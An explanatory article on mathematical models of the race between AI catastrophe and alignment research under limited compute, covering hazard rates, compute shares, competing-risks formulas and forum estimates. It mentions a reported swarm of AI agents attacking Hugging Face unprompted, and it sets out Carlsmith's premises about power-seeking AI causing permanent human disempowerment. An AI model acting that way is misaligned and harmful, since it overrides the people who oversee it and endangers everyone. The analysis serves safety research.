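# Models of the race between AI catastrophe and alignment progress under limited compute

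## The question these models ask and the terms they use

Models of the race between AI catastrophe and alignment progress describe two simultaneous processes mathematically. Capability research makes AI systems more powerful, and past some point a powerful system could permanently escape human control. Here, "catastrophe" means that irreversible loss of control unless a particular model defines it otherwise. Alignment research makes catastrophe less likely by trying to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It is part of safety research, which also covers interpretability (understanding what happens inside an AI system) and testing.

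Capability research and safety research draw on the same limited compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that an AI developer uses. A chip that is training a stronger model cannot also be used to test whether the last model was safe. The question is how likely catastrophe is before alignment is good enough under this constraint, and what changes the odds.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

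In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, asked for slower progress so that safety work could catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made this case because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei wanted developers to slow down, though not halt, to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and to spend that time on alignment. Writers on the subject call this pacing, in contrast to racing, where competition sets the speed of development.

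Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a game-theoretic model of pacing that appeared the same month. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. By November the proposals had become more specific. Amodei (2026) listed speed limits among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could better monitor their models. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reported Pachocki's proposal alongside President Trump's opposition to broad restrictions.

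Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak AI models of that time, and that it makes sense now because they can learn a great deal from current ones. In the terms used by models of the race, he believes that safety productivity has risen, meaning that a month of safety research provides more protection than it used to. He may be right, but Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, observes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard.

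Most of the numbers in the newest models come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example covers a takeoff period, the time from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors capped the risk each company may run, the chance would fall to about 40 percent. The AI Futures Project gave these figures as illustrations and said it was very uncertain about them, so any result a model derives from them is also illustrative and very uncertain.

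### Hazard, cumulative hazard and survival

Most of the models treat catastrophe as a random event with a hazard, which is the rate, usually per month, at which the event happens at a given moment if it has not happened yet. The total hazard over a period is the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of getting through the period without a catastrophe, called the survival probability, is e^(−H), so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

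Gan gives the simplest case. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard in later months matters only if the earlier months passed safely. A second year at the same rate brings the cumulative hazard to 0.24 and the probability to 21 percent. At this rate, the probability reaches one half after 69 months, or nearly six years.

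Cumulative hazard and the probability of catastrophe are almost equal when the hazard is small, but the probability falls further below the hazard as the hazard grows. A policy that removes a given fraction of the hazard therefore removes a smaller fraction of the probability in a dangerous world than in a fairly safe one. For example, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. If safety research halves that hazard to 0.693, the probability drops only to 50 percent. Halving a cumulative hazard of 0.12 lowers the probability from 11.3 percent to 5.8 percent, a reduction of nearly half.

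Unlike a probability, a hazard can also exceed 1. In Gan's scenario, which he fits to the AI Futures Project's example, the hazard at full speed rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month over the eighteen-month takeoff period. A month at that final rate would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. This steep rise reflects an assumption about how danger grows with capability, and it explains much of what Gan later recommends based on the model.

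Hazards from separate sources add, just as hazards from separate months do. The AI Futures Project suggests that each company might face a limit of about 1 percent existential risk a month. With three companies at the limit, the joint hazard is 0.03 a month. Over 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.54 and the probability of catastrophe is 42 percent, close to the group's own figure of 40 percent. The total keeps growing for as long as the companies stay at the limit, and after 30 months the cumulative hazard would be 0.90 and the probability 59 percent.

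### State hazard and step hazard

Whether slowing down helps depends on what kind of danger AI poses. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, because the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them, the more likely it is that one hits. A step risk comes from moving into a new state, and it generally does not depend on how long the move takes.

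In AI, state hazard is the danger that builds up for each month a system of a given capability exists, because a model in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger added by each gain in capability, however fast developers make it, because training a stronger model creates something whose properties nobody yet knows.

Gan's accounting shows how speed enters. Let F stand for capability, running from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. Let h(F) be the state hazard per month at capability F, and k(F) the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Leaving safety knowledge aside, the cumulative hazard of a steady climb is

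H = ∫ h(F) × (months spent per unit of capability at F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Speed appears only in the first integral. A developer that moves at half speed spends twice as many months at each level, so the first integral doubles. The second integral stays the same because the monthly step hazard halves while the number of months doubles.

In a hypothetical example, the state hazard is 0.02 a month at every capability level, and the step hazard adds up to 0.30 over the whole climb in capability.

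| Path | State hazard | Step hazard | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 18 months | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 48% |
| 12-month pause, then full speed | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 59% |
| Half speed, 36 months | 0.72 | 0.30 | 1.02 | 64% |
| Half speed, with safety research halving every hazard | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 40% |

In this example, slowing down makes things worse unless safety research uses the added time well enough. At half speed, the extra research has to cut hazards by at least 35 percent on average for the slower path to be better than the faster one. The same reasoning applies to a pause, which stops step hazard while it lasts but not state hazard, because the existing models are still there.

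The example holds the state hazard constant, so it doesn't show how much timing matters. In Gan's scenario, the state hazard before any safety knowledge rises from about 0.002 a month at the start of the takeoff period to 2.8 a month at the end. Waiting a month therefore adds almost no risk early on, but would very probably be fatal at the end without protection.

Authors disagree about whether AI is a step risk or a state risk. The EA Forum's page calls it perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, and McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, models it that way. He supposes that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research removes about one percentage point. Waiting then adds no danger from AI itself. The danger of waiting comes from other threats, such as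 nuclear war, that an aligned superintelligence could have prevented, and delay is worthwhile as long as those threats together add less than about one point a year. McAleese calls his own figures very uncertain. Fudenberg and Koh instead treat all the danger from AI as state risk. In their model, a frontier model that has outrun safety stays dangerous for as long as it remains ahead. Gan assumes for his scenario that the hazard is split evenly between the two kinds.

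The claim that speed leaves step hazard unchanged also has a limit. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) describe it in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a study of when faster technological growth lowers total risk, in a passage reproduced in 2PM's business commentary *Strategy* (2026). Running the same dangerous experiments sooner does not change their total risk, but if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, going faster increases the total risk. A developer that rushes three training runs into one month, with no time to study each result before starting the next, might well be in that position, and slowing down would then lower the step hazard too.

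### Three uses of compute, and shares of a growing stock

A developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Serving customers means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work, which engineers call inference. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) starts from a developer that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research (the research share), 5 percent into safety research (the safety share) and 45 percent into serving customers. Because the three shares must sum to one, a larger safety share has to come out of either capability research, which slows the developer down, or service to customers, which reduces its revenue but need not slow it down.

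The 50/5/45 split is a modelling assumption, and real developers may devote a larger share of compute to research. Gan interprets one developer's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) illustrate a disclosure form with a hypothetical company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 19 percent for customers and 4 percent for other research, including safety, with the rest used for misuse monitoring or left idle. The boundary between safety and capability research is disputed because safety research can also make models more capable. Larsen and Dean would count any work that does so as capability research.

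"Limited compute" can mean a fixed stock of compute or a growing one, and the amount available for safety research depends on which. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and gives 5 percent to safety research and 50 percent to capability research. If the stock is fixed, safety research gets 5 units every month, and doubling that amount means taking 5 units from something else. Gan instead lets the stock double every six months, in line with the growth of training compute since the early 2010s. The same 5 percent share is then 10 units after six months, 20 after a year and 40 after eighteen months. Capability research grows just as fast, from 50 units to 400, and remains ten times as large.

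With this growth, the developer's stock of compute quadruples to 400 units after a year, so the 50 units that once took half of it now take one eighth. A developer that pauses for a year can then follow its original path of capability research, a year late, with far more compute left over for safety.

Anyone who builds such a model must also decide whether the pace of safety research depends on its share of compute or on the amount. Gan assumes it depends on the share. In his scenario, a month of research at 5 percent of compute removes about 8 percent of later hazard at both the beginning and the end of the takeoff period, even though that share amounts to eight times as many chips by the end. Someone who thinks that more chips mean more alignment progress would find this assumption pessimistic.

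### Four ways to represent alignment

The models differ most in how they represent alignment. It can be an event, where researchers solve the problem at a random time and end the danger if catastrophe hasn't happened first. Gan treats it as a stock of safety knowledge that grows with research and scales down every later hazard, but never to zero. Fudenberg and Koh treat it as a level of capability that rises at a steady rate and below which there is no danger. Armstrong and colleagues (2016) and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) study races in which it is a level of care that each developer chooses once, with more care meaning slower development.

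A six-month pause in capability research has a different effect in each kind of model. If alignment is an event, the solution has six more months to arrive, but existing AI systems may still cause a catastrophe. If alignment is a stock, the pause makes every later AI system somewhat less dangerous. If it is a threshold, safety can gain on the frontier during the pause, but once it has caught up, waiting longer doesn't reduce the current hazard. If developers choose their level of care only once, the model has no later date at which they could pause, so it can represent only a general preference for safety over speed.

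## Catastrophe and a solution to alignment as competing hazards

When alignment is treated as an event, the outcome depends on whether the solution or catastrophe comes first. The forum post *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* frames the question as whether people solve alignment before superintelligent AI kills everyone. Medical statisticians use a standard model for such questions, called competing risks, to study patients who could die of any of several causes. Some forum writers simulate dates for the two events, but the simplest version of the model needs only two hazards and one formula. The derivation applying that formula to AI here is original, and its hazards are illustrative.

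### The probability that catastrophe comes first

Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2007), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, build the model from cause-specific hazards. Each kind of event has its own hazard, which is the rate at which it occurs while no event of any kind has happened yet. For AI, c(t) is the hazard of catastrophe at time t, and a(t) is the hazard of a lasting solution to alignment. "Hazard" doesn't imply harm here, so a high a(t) is desirable.

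The two hazards add up to the rate at which the race ends, so the probability that it is still undecided at time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [c(u) + a(u)] du).

For catastrophe to win at time t, the race must still be undecided, which has probability S(t), and catastrophe must happen in the next short interval dt, which has probability c(t) dt. Adding up these chances over all times gives

P(catastrophe first) = ∫₀^∞ c(t) · exp(−∫₀ᵗ [c(u) + a(u)] du) dt.

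Stopping the outer integral at a date T gives the probability that catastrophe has come first by then. If both hazards are constant, the integrals simplify to

Suppose that, until one of them happens, catastrophe has a constant hazard rate c and a solution to alignment has a constant hazard rate a. The probability that catastrophe comes first is then c / (c + a), and the probability that it comes first and happens by time T is c / (c + a) × (1 − e^(−(c + a)T)).

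Suppose catastrophe has a hazard of 1 percent a month and a solution has a hazard of 3 percent a month. In the long run, catastrophe comes first with probability 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. After 24 months, the cumulative hazard of both events together is 24 × 0.04 = 0.96, so the probability that neither has happened is e^(−0.96), or 38 percent. There is a 15 percent chance that catastrophe has happened and a 46 percent chance that researchers have solved alignment (the three figures don't add up to 100 because of rounding).

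Calculating each probability as though the other event could not happen overstates both. In this example it would give 21 percent for catastrophe and 51 percent for a solution within 24 months. Putter and colleagues demonstrate the error with data on 329 men with HIV in Amsterdam, who could first develop either AIDS or a form of the virus with a worse prognosis. Separate calculations give probabilities of 57 and 50 percent for these two first events within 13 years, which is impossible because they add up to more than 100 percent. The competing-risks formula gives 41 and 38 percent.

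*Understanding competing risks* (Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues, 2011) explains the model as a simulation in two steps. The sum of the hazards determines when the first event happens, and their relative size at that moment determines the probability of each event. In the example, the combined hazard of 4 percent a month means the race lasts 25 months on average, and whenever it ends, the odds are three to one in favour of a solution. With constant hazards, a race that is still undecided after two years has the same 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe as it had at the start.

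### When compute drives both hazards

Let K be a developer's total compute, x its research share and s its safety share. Suppose that

c = A(xK)^ε and a = B(sK)^δ.

A and B are constants that convert research into hazard. The exponents ε and δ determine how strongly each hazard responds to compute. With an exponent of 1/2, quadrupling compute doubles the hazard.

The first equation follows from Gan's assumption that capability advances at a speed proportional to (xK)^ε, with ε = 1/2 in the numerical scenario. If all danger is step hazard and each unit of capability adds the same amount of it, the monthly hazard of catastrophe is proportional to that speed. The second equation gives safety research the same form to allow comparison, whereas in Gan's model safety research depends on the share of compute rather than the amount.

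If the exponents are equal, K^ε appears in both hazards and cancels:

P(catastrophe first) = Ax^ε / (Ax^ε + Bs^ε).

If both hazards scale with compute by the same exponent, more compute ends the race sooner without changing the odds. This also holds when compute grows over time, because the ratio of the hazards stays the same. Suppose compute doubles every six months, both exponents are 1/2, and the hazards start at 1 percent a month for catastrophe and 3 percent for a solution. The race then has an 87 percent chance of ending within 24 months, compared with 62 percent if compute stays fixed. The long-run probability of catastrophe is 25 percent in both cases.

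But the cancellation is fragile. In the table, the hazards start at 1 and 3 percent a month, and compute then quadruples once while the shares stay the same.

| What responds to compute | Catastrophe, per month | Solution, per month | Catastrophe first, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 1% | 3% | 25% |
| Both hazards, exponents of 1/2 | 2% | 6% | 25% |
| Catastrophe with exponent 1/2, solution with 1/4 | 2% | 4.2% | 32% |
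| Catastrophe with exponent 1/4, solution with 1/2 | 1.4% | 6% | 19% |
| Only the hazard of catastrophe | 2% | 3% | 40% |
| Only the hazard of a solution | 1% | 6% | 14% |

In the last two rows, one process runs on calendar time, regardless of compute. Alignment research might do so if it depends mainly on people thinking, or on experiments that take months however many chips they use. More compute then makes AI more dangerous without bringing a solution closer. The danger runs on calendar time if it is all state hazard, because existing models present the same risk each month even if the developer installs new chips. In that case, extra compute improves the odds of solving alignment before a catastrophe, as long as it does not also produce more dangerous models. The assumed exponents therefore matter at least as much as the amount of compute.

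The cancellation also fails when there is a deadline. Suppose governments will end dangerous AI development after 24 months, so only events before then count. With both exponents at 1/2, quadrupling compute raises the probability of catastrophe by the deadline from 15 to 21 percent and the probability of a solution from 46 to 64 percent. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the world would fare if neither had happened by the deadline.

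How the developer divides its compute affects the odds even when total compute does not. Suppose A = B, both exponents are 1/2, and the developer uses half of its compute for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. The ratio of the catastrophe hazard to the solution hazard is then √(0.50/0.05) = 3.16, and catastrophe comes first with probability 3.16/4.16, or 76 percent. If the developer doubles the safety share to 10 percent by taking compute from serving customers, the ratio falls to √5 = 2.24 and the probability to 69 percent. Halving the capability share to 25 percent would have the same effect on the odds but would move five times as much compute.

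Setting A equal to B assumes, without evidence, that a chip used for safety research does as much to bring about a solution as the same chip would do to bring about catastrophe if used for capability research. If B were ten times A, the same doubling of the safety share would lower the probability from 24 to 18 percent. Doubling the share still lowers the probability when the ratio of A to B changes, but the starting probability depends almost entirely on that ratio, which nobody has measured.

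Policies that slow both kinds of research are harder to judge. Allignol and colleagues point out that a medical treatment can reduce the hazard of an event and still make that event more likely in the end, if it reduces the competing hazard by a larger proportion. Suppose a restriction on AI development cuts the hazard of catastrophe from 1 to 0.5 percent a month and the hazard of a solution from 3 to 1 percent, perhaps because safety researchers lose access to strong models. The long-run probability of catastrophe rises from 25 to 33 percent. But the probability that a catastrophe has happened within 24 months falls from 15 to 10 percent, and the cumulative probability stays lower with the restriction for about the first seven years. Someone who expects to improve the policy before then could reasonably support the restriction.

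### Whether a solution is one event

Many researchers doubt that alignment will be solved at a single moment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. The same article notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, still fears there will be too little time to iterate. *How hard a problem is alignment* guesses that the work is 10 to 20 percent done, which makes sense only if progress is gradual. A single solution event could occur if an AI system did the remaining research itself, but *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* denies that an "AI scientist" will solve the problem.

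Suppose a solution takes ten steps in sequence, each with a hazard of 30 percent a month. The average wait is still 33 months, as it was with a single step at 3 percent. A solution comes first only if every step happens before catastrophe, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − (0.30/0.31)^10, or 28 percent. That is close to the 25 percent for a single step, so the number of steps hardly matters while the hazard of catastrophe is constant.

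The number of steps a solution takes matters much more if the danger is growing. In one example, the hazard of catastrophe starts at 1 percent a month and doubles every year, while the average wait for a solution remains 33 months. Catastrophe then comes first with probability 48 percent if the solution is a single event with a constant hazard, and 64 percent if it takes so many small steps that it arrives almost exactly at 33 months. This is because a single event has a 30 percent chance of happening in the first year, when the danger is still low, whereas a long sequence of steps has almost no chance of being finished by then. The simple formula is therefore likely to be too optimistic if alignment is cumulative work and the danger rises steeply.

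These calculations still assume that the steps give no protection until the last one is complete. If each step makes current AI systems somewhat safer, the hazard of catastrophe falls with each step, and it is better to model alignment as a stock of knowledge than as the end of a race.

### Whether a solution lasts and everyone uses it

The formula also treats a solution as permanent. Gan's model similarly relies on safety knowledge carrying over to later models, and its guarantees require more productive research when that knowledge loses value. This assumption may not hold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that most current alignment techniques should work only for a limited range of capabilities. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A technique that works on this year's models could fail on a later one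 without obvious warning.

If a solution is temporary, the race becomes what Putter and colleagues call a multi-state model, which follows events after the first one. Suppose that a solution removes all danger while it works but fails at a rate of 1 percent a month, after which researchers have to find another at the original rate of 3 percent a month. Each solution lasts more than eight years on average, but the probability of catastrophe within ten years is 36 percent, compared with 25 percent if solutions are permanent. With temporary solutions, the probability approaches 100 percent in the long run because every failure starts another race.

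Incomplete adoption has a similar effect. If researchers find a permanent solution but one developer ignores it, some hazard remains. If the remaining hazard is a tenth of the original, or 0.1 percent a month, it adds up to 0.12 over the ten years after the solution, which gives an 11 percent chance of catastrophe in that period. Since the solution comes first with probability 75 percent, the total probability of catastrophe rises from 25 to about 33 percent. In the formula, a(t) must therefore be the hazard of a solution being both discovered and adopted by every developer who could cause a catastrophe.

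### Whether the two times are independent

Textbook models of competing hazards often assume that each possible event has its own hidden date and that people observe only the earliest. The dates of an AI catastrophe and a solution to alignment are probably correlated, so learning one would help predict the other, although the simplest assumption is that they are independent. If alignment is hard, researchers will take longer to solve it, and models built before then will be more dangerous. A discovery that makes AI systems better researchers could make both events happen sooner.

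The formula for the probability of catastrophe holds whether or not the two events are independent, because each cause-specific hazard is already defined for a world in which the other event could have happened first. Independence matters when we change one hazard and predict the result, as any policy question requires. According to Putter and colleagues, the problem dates back to Bernoulli's eighteenth-century study of how eradicating smallpox would affect mortality. The main objection to such calculations is that removing one cause of death may change the risk from the others. Here the corresponding mistake would be to double a(t) and assume that c(t) stays the same.

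*A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves that a model with independent dates can exactly reproduce any observed pattern of first events, whether or not the true dates depend on each other. Observing which event comes first therefore cannot show whether the dates are independent, and a good fit by such a model is no evidence that they are. The proof builds the model by dividing the rate at which each event is happening at each time by the probability that nothing has happened yet. It then uses the result as that event's hazard and treats the events as independent.

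Tsiatis gives an example with two causes of death. The true probability of surviving the first cause alone until time t is e^(−0.1t), which is 37 percent at t = 10. A parameter sets how strongly the hidden dates depend on each other, but it does not affect this probability. Even with perfect data, an analyst who wrongly assumed independence would calculate 14 percent when the parameter is 0.02 and less than 1 percent when it is 0.1.

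Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the monthly hazards are 0.5 percent for catastrophe and 5 percent for a solution. If it is hard, they are 1.5 and 1 percent. Catastrophe comes first with probability 9 percent in the easy case and 60 percent in the hard one, which averages to 35 percent. Using the average hazards of 1 and 3 percent would instead give 25 percent.

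Suppose we had a record of thousands of planets that went through this race, but couldn't tell which had easy problems. As the easy cases dropped out, the measured hazard of catastrophe would drift from 1 percent towards 1.5, and that of a solution from 3 percent towards 1. A model could fit this record perfectly by treating all the planets as alike, the two dates as independent, and the hazards as changing over time. Under that model, doubling the hazard of a solution would cut the probability of catastrophe from 35 to 18 percent. The actual probability would fall only to 24 percent, because the planets still in danger would mostly be those with hard problems.

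Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, established conditions under which measurable differences between cases reveal the dependence between the two hidden dates. More recent methods use a factor assumed to affect one date but not the other. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) derives a test that can sometimes refute this kind of assumption, although nobody can verify the assumption directly. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026), however, finds that without restrictions the possible answers cover a wide range, and that restrictions that narrow the range are not testable.

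The first race shows how wide that range can be. After 24 months, 15 percent of such races have ended in catastrophe and 46 percent in a solution. If no solution had been possible, the share ending in catastrophe by then could have been anywhere from 15 percent, if none of the solved races would have done so, to 62 percent, if all of them would have. Assuming that the two hazards are independent gives 21 percent, near the bottom of the range, but the recorded outcomes give no reason to prefer that assumption. Humanity will also have only one race to study rather than thousands, so any claim about the dependence between the hazards has to come from an understanding of AI systems.

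### If alignment may have no solution

A constant hazard of 3 percent a month implies that researchers will certainly solve alignment given enough time, which is a strong assumption. *Against racing to AGI* describes the technical difficulty of alignment as hotly disputed, and argues that there can be no decisive evidence either way until sufficiently capable AI systems exist.

Suppose there is an even chance that the hazard of a solution is 6 percent a month and an even chance that it is zero. The average is still 3 percent. If alignment is solvable, catastrophe comes first with probability 1/(1 + 6), or 14 percent. If it is not, catastrophe is certain in the long run. The overall probability of catastrophe is therefore 57 percent, more than double the 25 percent given by the average hazard. Raising the hazard of a solution from 3 percent to 6 lowers the probability of catastrophe by only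 11 percentage points, while reducing it to zero raises that probability by 75.

Even a 10 percent chance that alignment is unsolvable raises the long-run probability of catastrophe from 25 to 31 percent, if the hazard of a solution is otherwise 3.3 percent so that the average stays the same. More productive safety research cannot reduce that probability below 10 percent. If alignment is as likely to be unsolvable as solvable, doubling the hazard of a solution in the solvable case reduces the probability of catastrophe only from 57 to 54 percent, compared with 25 to 14 percent in the original example. Doubt about solvability therefore strengthens the case for being able to stop, rather than relying on research alone.

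If alignment is unsolvable, catastrophe is certain because the model lets the hazard continue forever. Over 24 months, the possibility that alignment is unsolvable raises the probability of catastrophe only from 15 to 16 percent. A society that could recognise failure and permanently remove the hazard after two years would avoid nearly all of the additional risk, but it would have to give up the dangerous systems as well as halt capability research.

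The passage of time gives some evidence about which case holds. If the race is still undecided after 24 months, the chance that alignment is unsolvable rises from 50 to 81 percent, since a hazard of 6 percent would probably have produced a solution by then. The probability of eventual catastrophe rises to 84 percent, whereas in the model with a known, constant hazard it would still be 25 percent. This inference assumes that alignment is either unsolvable or has a constant 6 percent hazard of being solved. Two years would also pass without success if a solution needed many steps, or if the hazard started low and rose as researchers got better models to study. Medical statisticians face a similar difficulty with cure models, in which some patients never experience the event. *No cure for cure models* gives an example in which the data appear to contain such a group, and pass formal tests for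 it, although every patient would eventually have had the event.

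## Forum models that compare dates for alignment and catastrophe

Many people are willing to guess a date for an AI catastrophe, but few could estimate its monthly hazard. Writers on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk, have therefore modeled the race using guessed dates. They randomly draw a date for a solution to alignment and a date for catastrophe, record which comes first, and repeat this many times. If the two dates are independent, the result matches the competing-hazards formula, with each hazard calculated from the distribution of its dates.

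### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known of these models amends an earlier one that has no dates apart from a deadline. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, argues that an existential catastrophe will happen by 2070 if six premises are all true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science and strategy.
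2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

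The probability of each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six gives the probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5 percent in 2021 and more than 10 percent by May 2022. Small increases in the six probabilities can produce a revision of that size. If each were 60 percent, the product would be 4.7 percent, and if each were 68 percent, it would be about 10 percent.

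Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected in 2022 that under this structure, catastrophe happens only if six things all go wrong. He thinks catastrophe is the default and that several things have to go right to prevent it. Soares did not give numbers for his version, but if, for example, six things must go right and each has a 60 percent chance, the probability of catastrophe is 95 percent.

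Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, raises a related problem with a newer, multi-layered model. Grossi argues that someone with no opinion about any of the layers should assign doom a higher probability than first seems right, because of how the layers relate to one another.

The product also leaves out timing, because the third premise has a single probability regardless of whether the first dangerous system arrives in 2025 or 2069. Carlsmith does note that if AI capabilities grow very quickly, people have less time to learn from failures and correct them.

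### Alignment before AGI

Apart Research, an AI safety group, made an early attempt to add dates in a 2022 post, *Safety timelines*. Fourteen people at a meeting in London wrote down when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Very few had considered when researchers would solve alignment, and those who gave a date settled on 2037.

The post turns that guess into a normal distribution centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years. It draws dates from this distribution and from forecasts of AGI on the prediction website Metaculus, and finds that alignment comes first 58.73 percent of the time. The two decimal places are not meaningful, since the post describes its distribution as an illustration.

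It then adjusts an average probability of doom, 28.73 percent, taken from 24 researchers' estimates. If AGI arrives in year y, the adjusted probability is

28.73% × [1 − 0.9 × P(alignment solved by y)],

where 0.9 is the assumed chance that a solution leads to human flourishing. For AGI in 2028, the chance that alignment has already been solved is 18 percent, and the probability of doom is 24 percent. For AGI in 2037 the probability of doom is 16 percent, and for 2047 it is 7 percent.

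This adjustment probably counts safety research twice. Someone who gives a 30 percent chance of doom has usually already allowed for the work safety researchers will do before AGI arrives, as the post acknowledges in a footnote. The average was also questionable, because two researchers replied that the post had misrepresented their estimates. One of them had given 30 percent for a specific way of building AGI with a technique called debate, and thought the figure for debate in general might be about 10 percent.

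### A race with three possible winners

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates studied how uncertainty about Carlsmith's six probabilities affects their product, and planned a second essay on the structure of such models. The second essay, a 2023 entry in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, combines Carlsmith's premises with Apart Research's idea that the date of a solution is uncertain. It compares Carlsmith's model to a hurdles race with one runner, where the outcome depends only on whether the runner finishes. The new model has three runners, and the first to finish determines what happens to humanity.

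- **Out-of-control AI** follows Carlsmith's steps, except that each step now takes time. The model assumes that someone invents advanced AI before 2070, because the contest asked about that case.
- **Alignment** finishes when researchers find a solution so complete that the risk of out-of-control AI falls to zero.
- **Unrelated catastrophe** covers a permanent totalitarian government, extinction from causes such as an asteroid or pandemic, and the deliberate use of AI to kill or subjugate humanity. Deliberate misuse belongs here because the contest asked only about loss of control.

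In each of thousands of simulated races, the model first uses probabilities to determine whether each step towards catastrophe happens. It then draws the time each step takes, adds up the times for catastrophe and for alignment, and records which comes first. The probabilities stay fixed at their averages, so any change in the result comes from adding dates.

Most of the inputs come from the author's 2022 survey of readers of LessWrong, the EA Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten. The discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* refers to 42 sets of answers. On average, respondents gave a 17.8 percent chance of catastrophe if AI is invented, including a 9.7 percent chance of one caused by out-of-control AI. Their median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the author asked, and their median date for alignment was 2060.

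The estimates depend on who is surveyed and how their answers are averaged. A reader of *Dissolving AI Risk* pointed to a 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk, whose typical estimates were between 20 and 40 percent. *Dissolving AI Risk* obtained two figures from the same 2022 survey: 1.6 percent with a geometric mean of odds, which gives great weight to very low estimates, and 9.65 percent with an ordinary average.

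Without dates, the model gives a 9.8 percent risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe. With them, the risk is 6.7 percent, about a third lower. The essay describes this as an increase in one place, but its figures show a decrease. If AI is invented in 2070 instead of 2024, the risk roughly halves, because researchers have more time to solve alignment. Each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance that humanity survives to enjoy a good future with AI, although the author doubts the model is good enough to support this estimate.

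### Why a gap between medians says little

The survey's median dates put alignment three to six years after catastrophe. The simulation's result is more hopeful because people disagree about the dates, so alignment sometimes comes first even though its median date is later.

Suppose the median dates are 2055 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment, and both dates follow independent normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The probability that alignment comes first is 24 percent if the standard deviation is five years and 43 percent if it is 20 years. If it is zero, catastrophe is certain to come first. A claim that alignment is "five years behind" is therefore compatible with very different risks.

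The results depend as much on which event alignment must precede as on the spread of the dates. *Safety timelines* requires alignment to arrive before AGI, whereas the three-runner model requires it only before catastrophe, which could be years later. Only one person in the 2022 survey expected alignment before the invention of AI, but about 20 percent of responses put it before catastrophe. Among respondents who thought alignment was possible within a century, 65 percent expected it before catastrophe. These two percentages are hard to reconcile unless fewer than half of respondents expected alignment within a century. In that case, the median of 2060 probably leaves out people who gave no date.

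### What the fall from 9.8 to 6.7 percent depends on

Part of the reduction is unrelated to alignment. If a pandemic destroys humanity in 2040, AI cannot do so in 2050, so the risk from AI falls even though humanity is no safer. The author acknowledges that much of the probability moved to other disasters.

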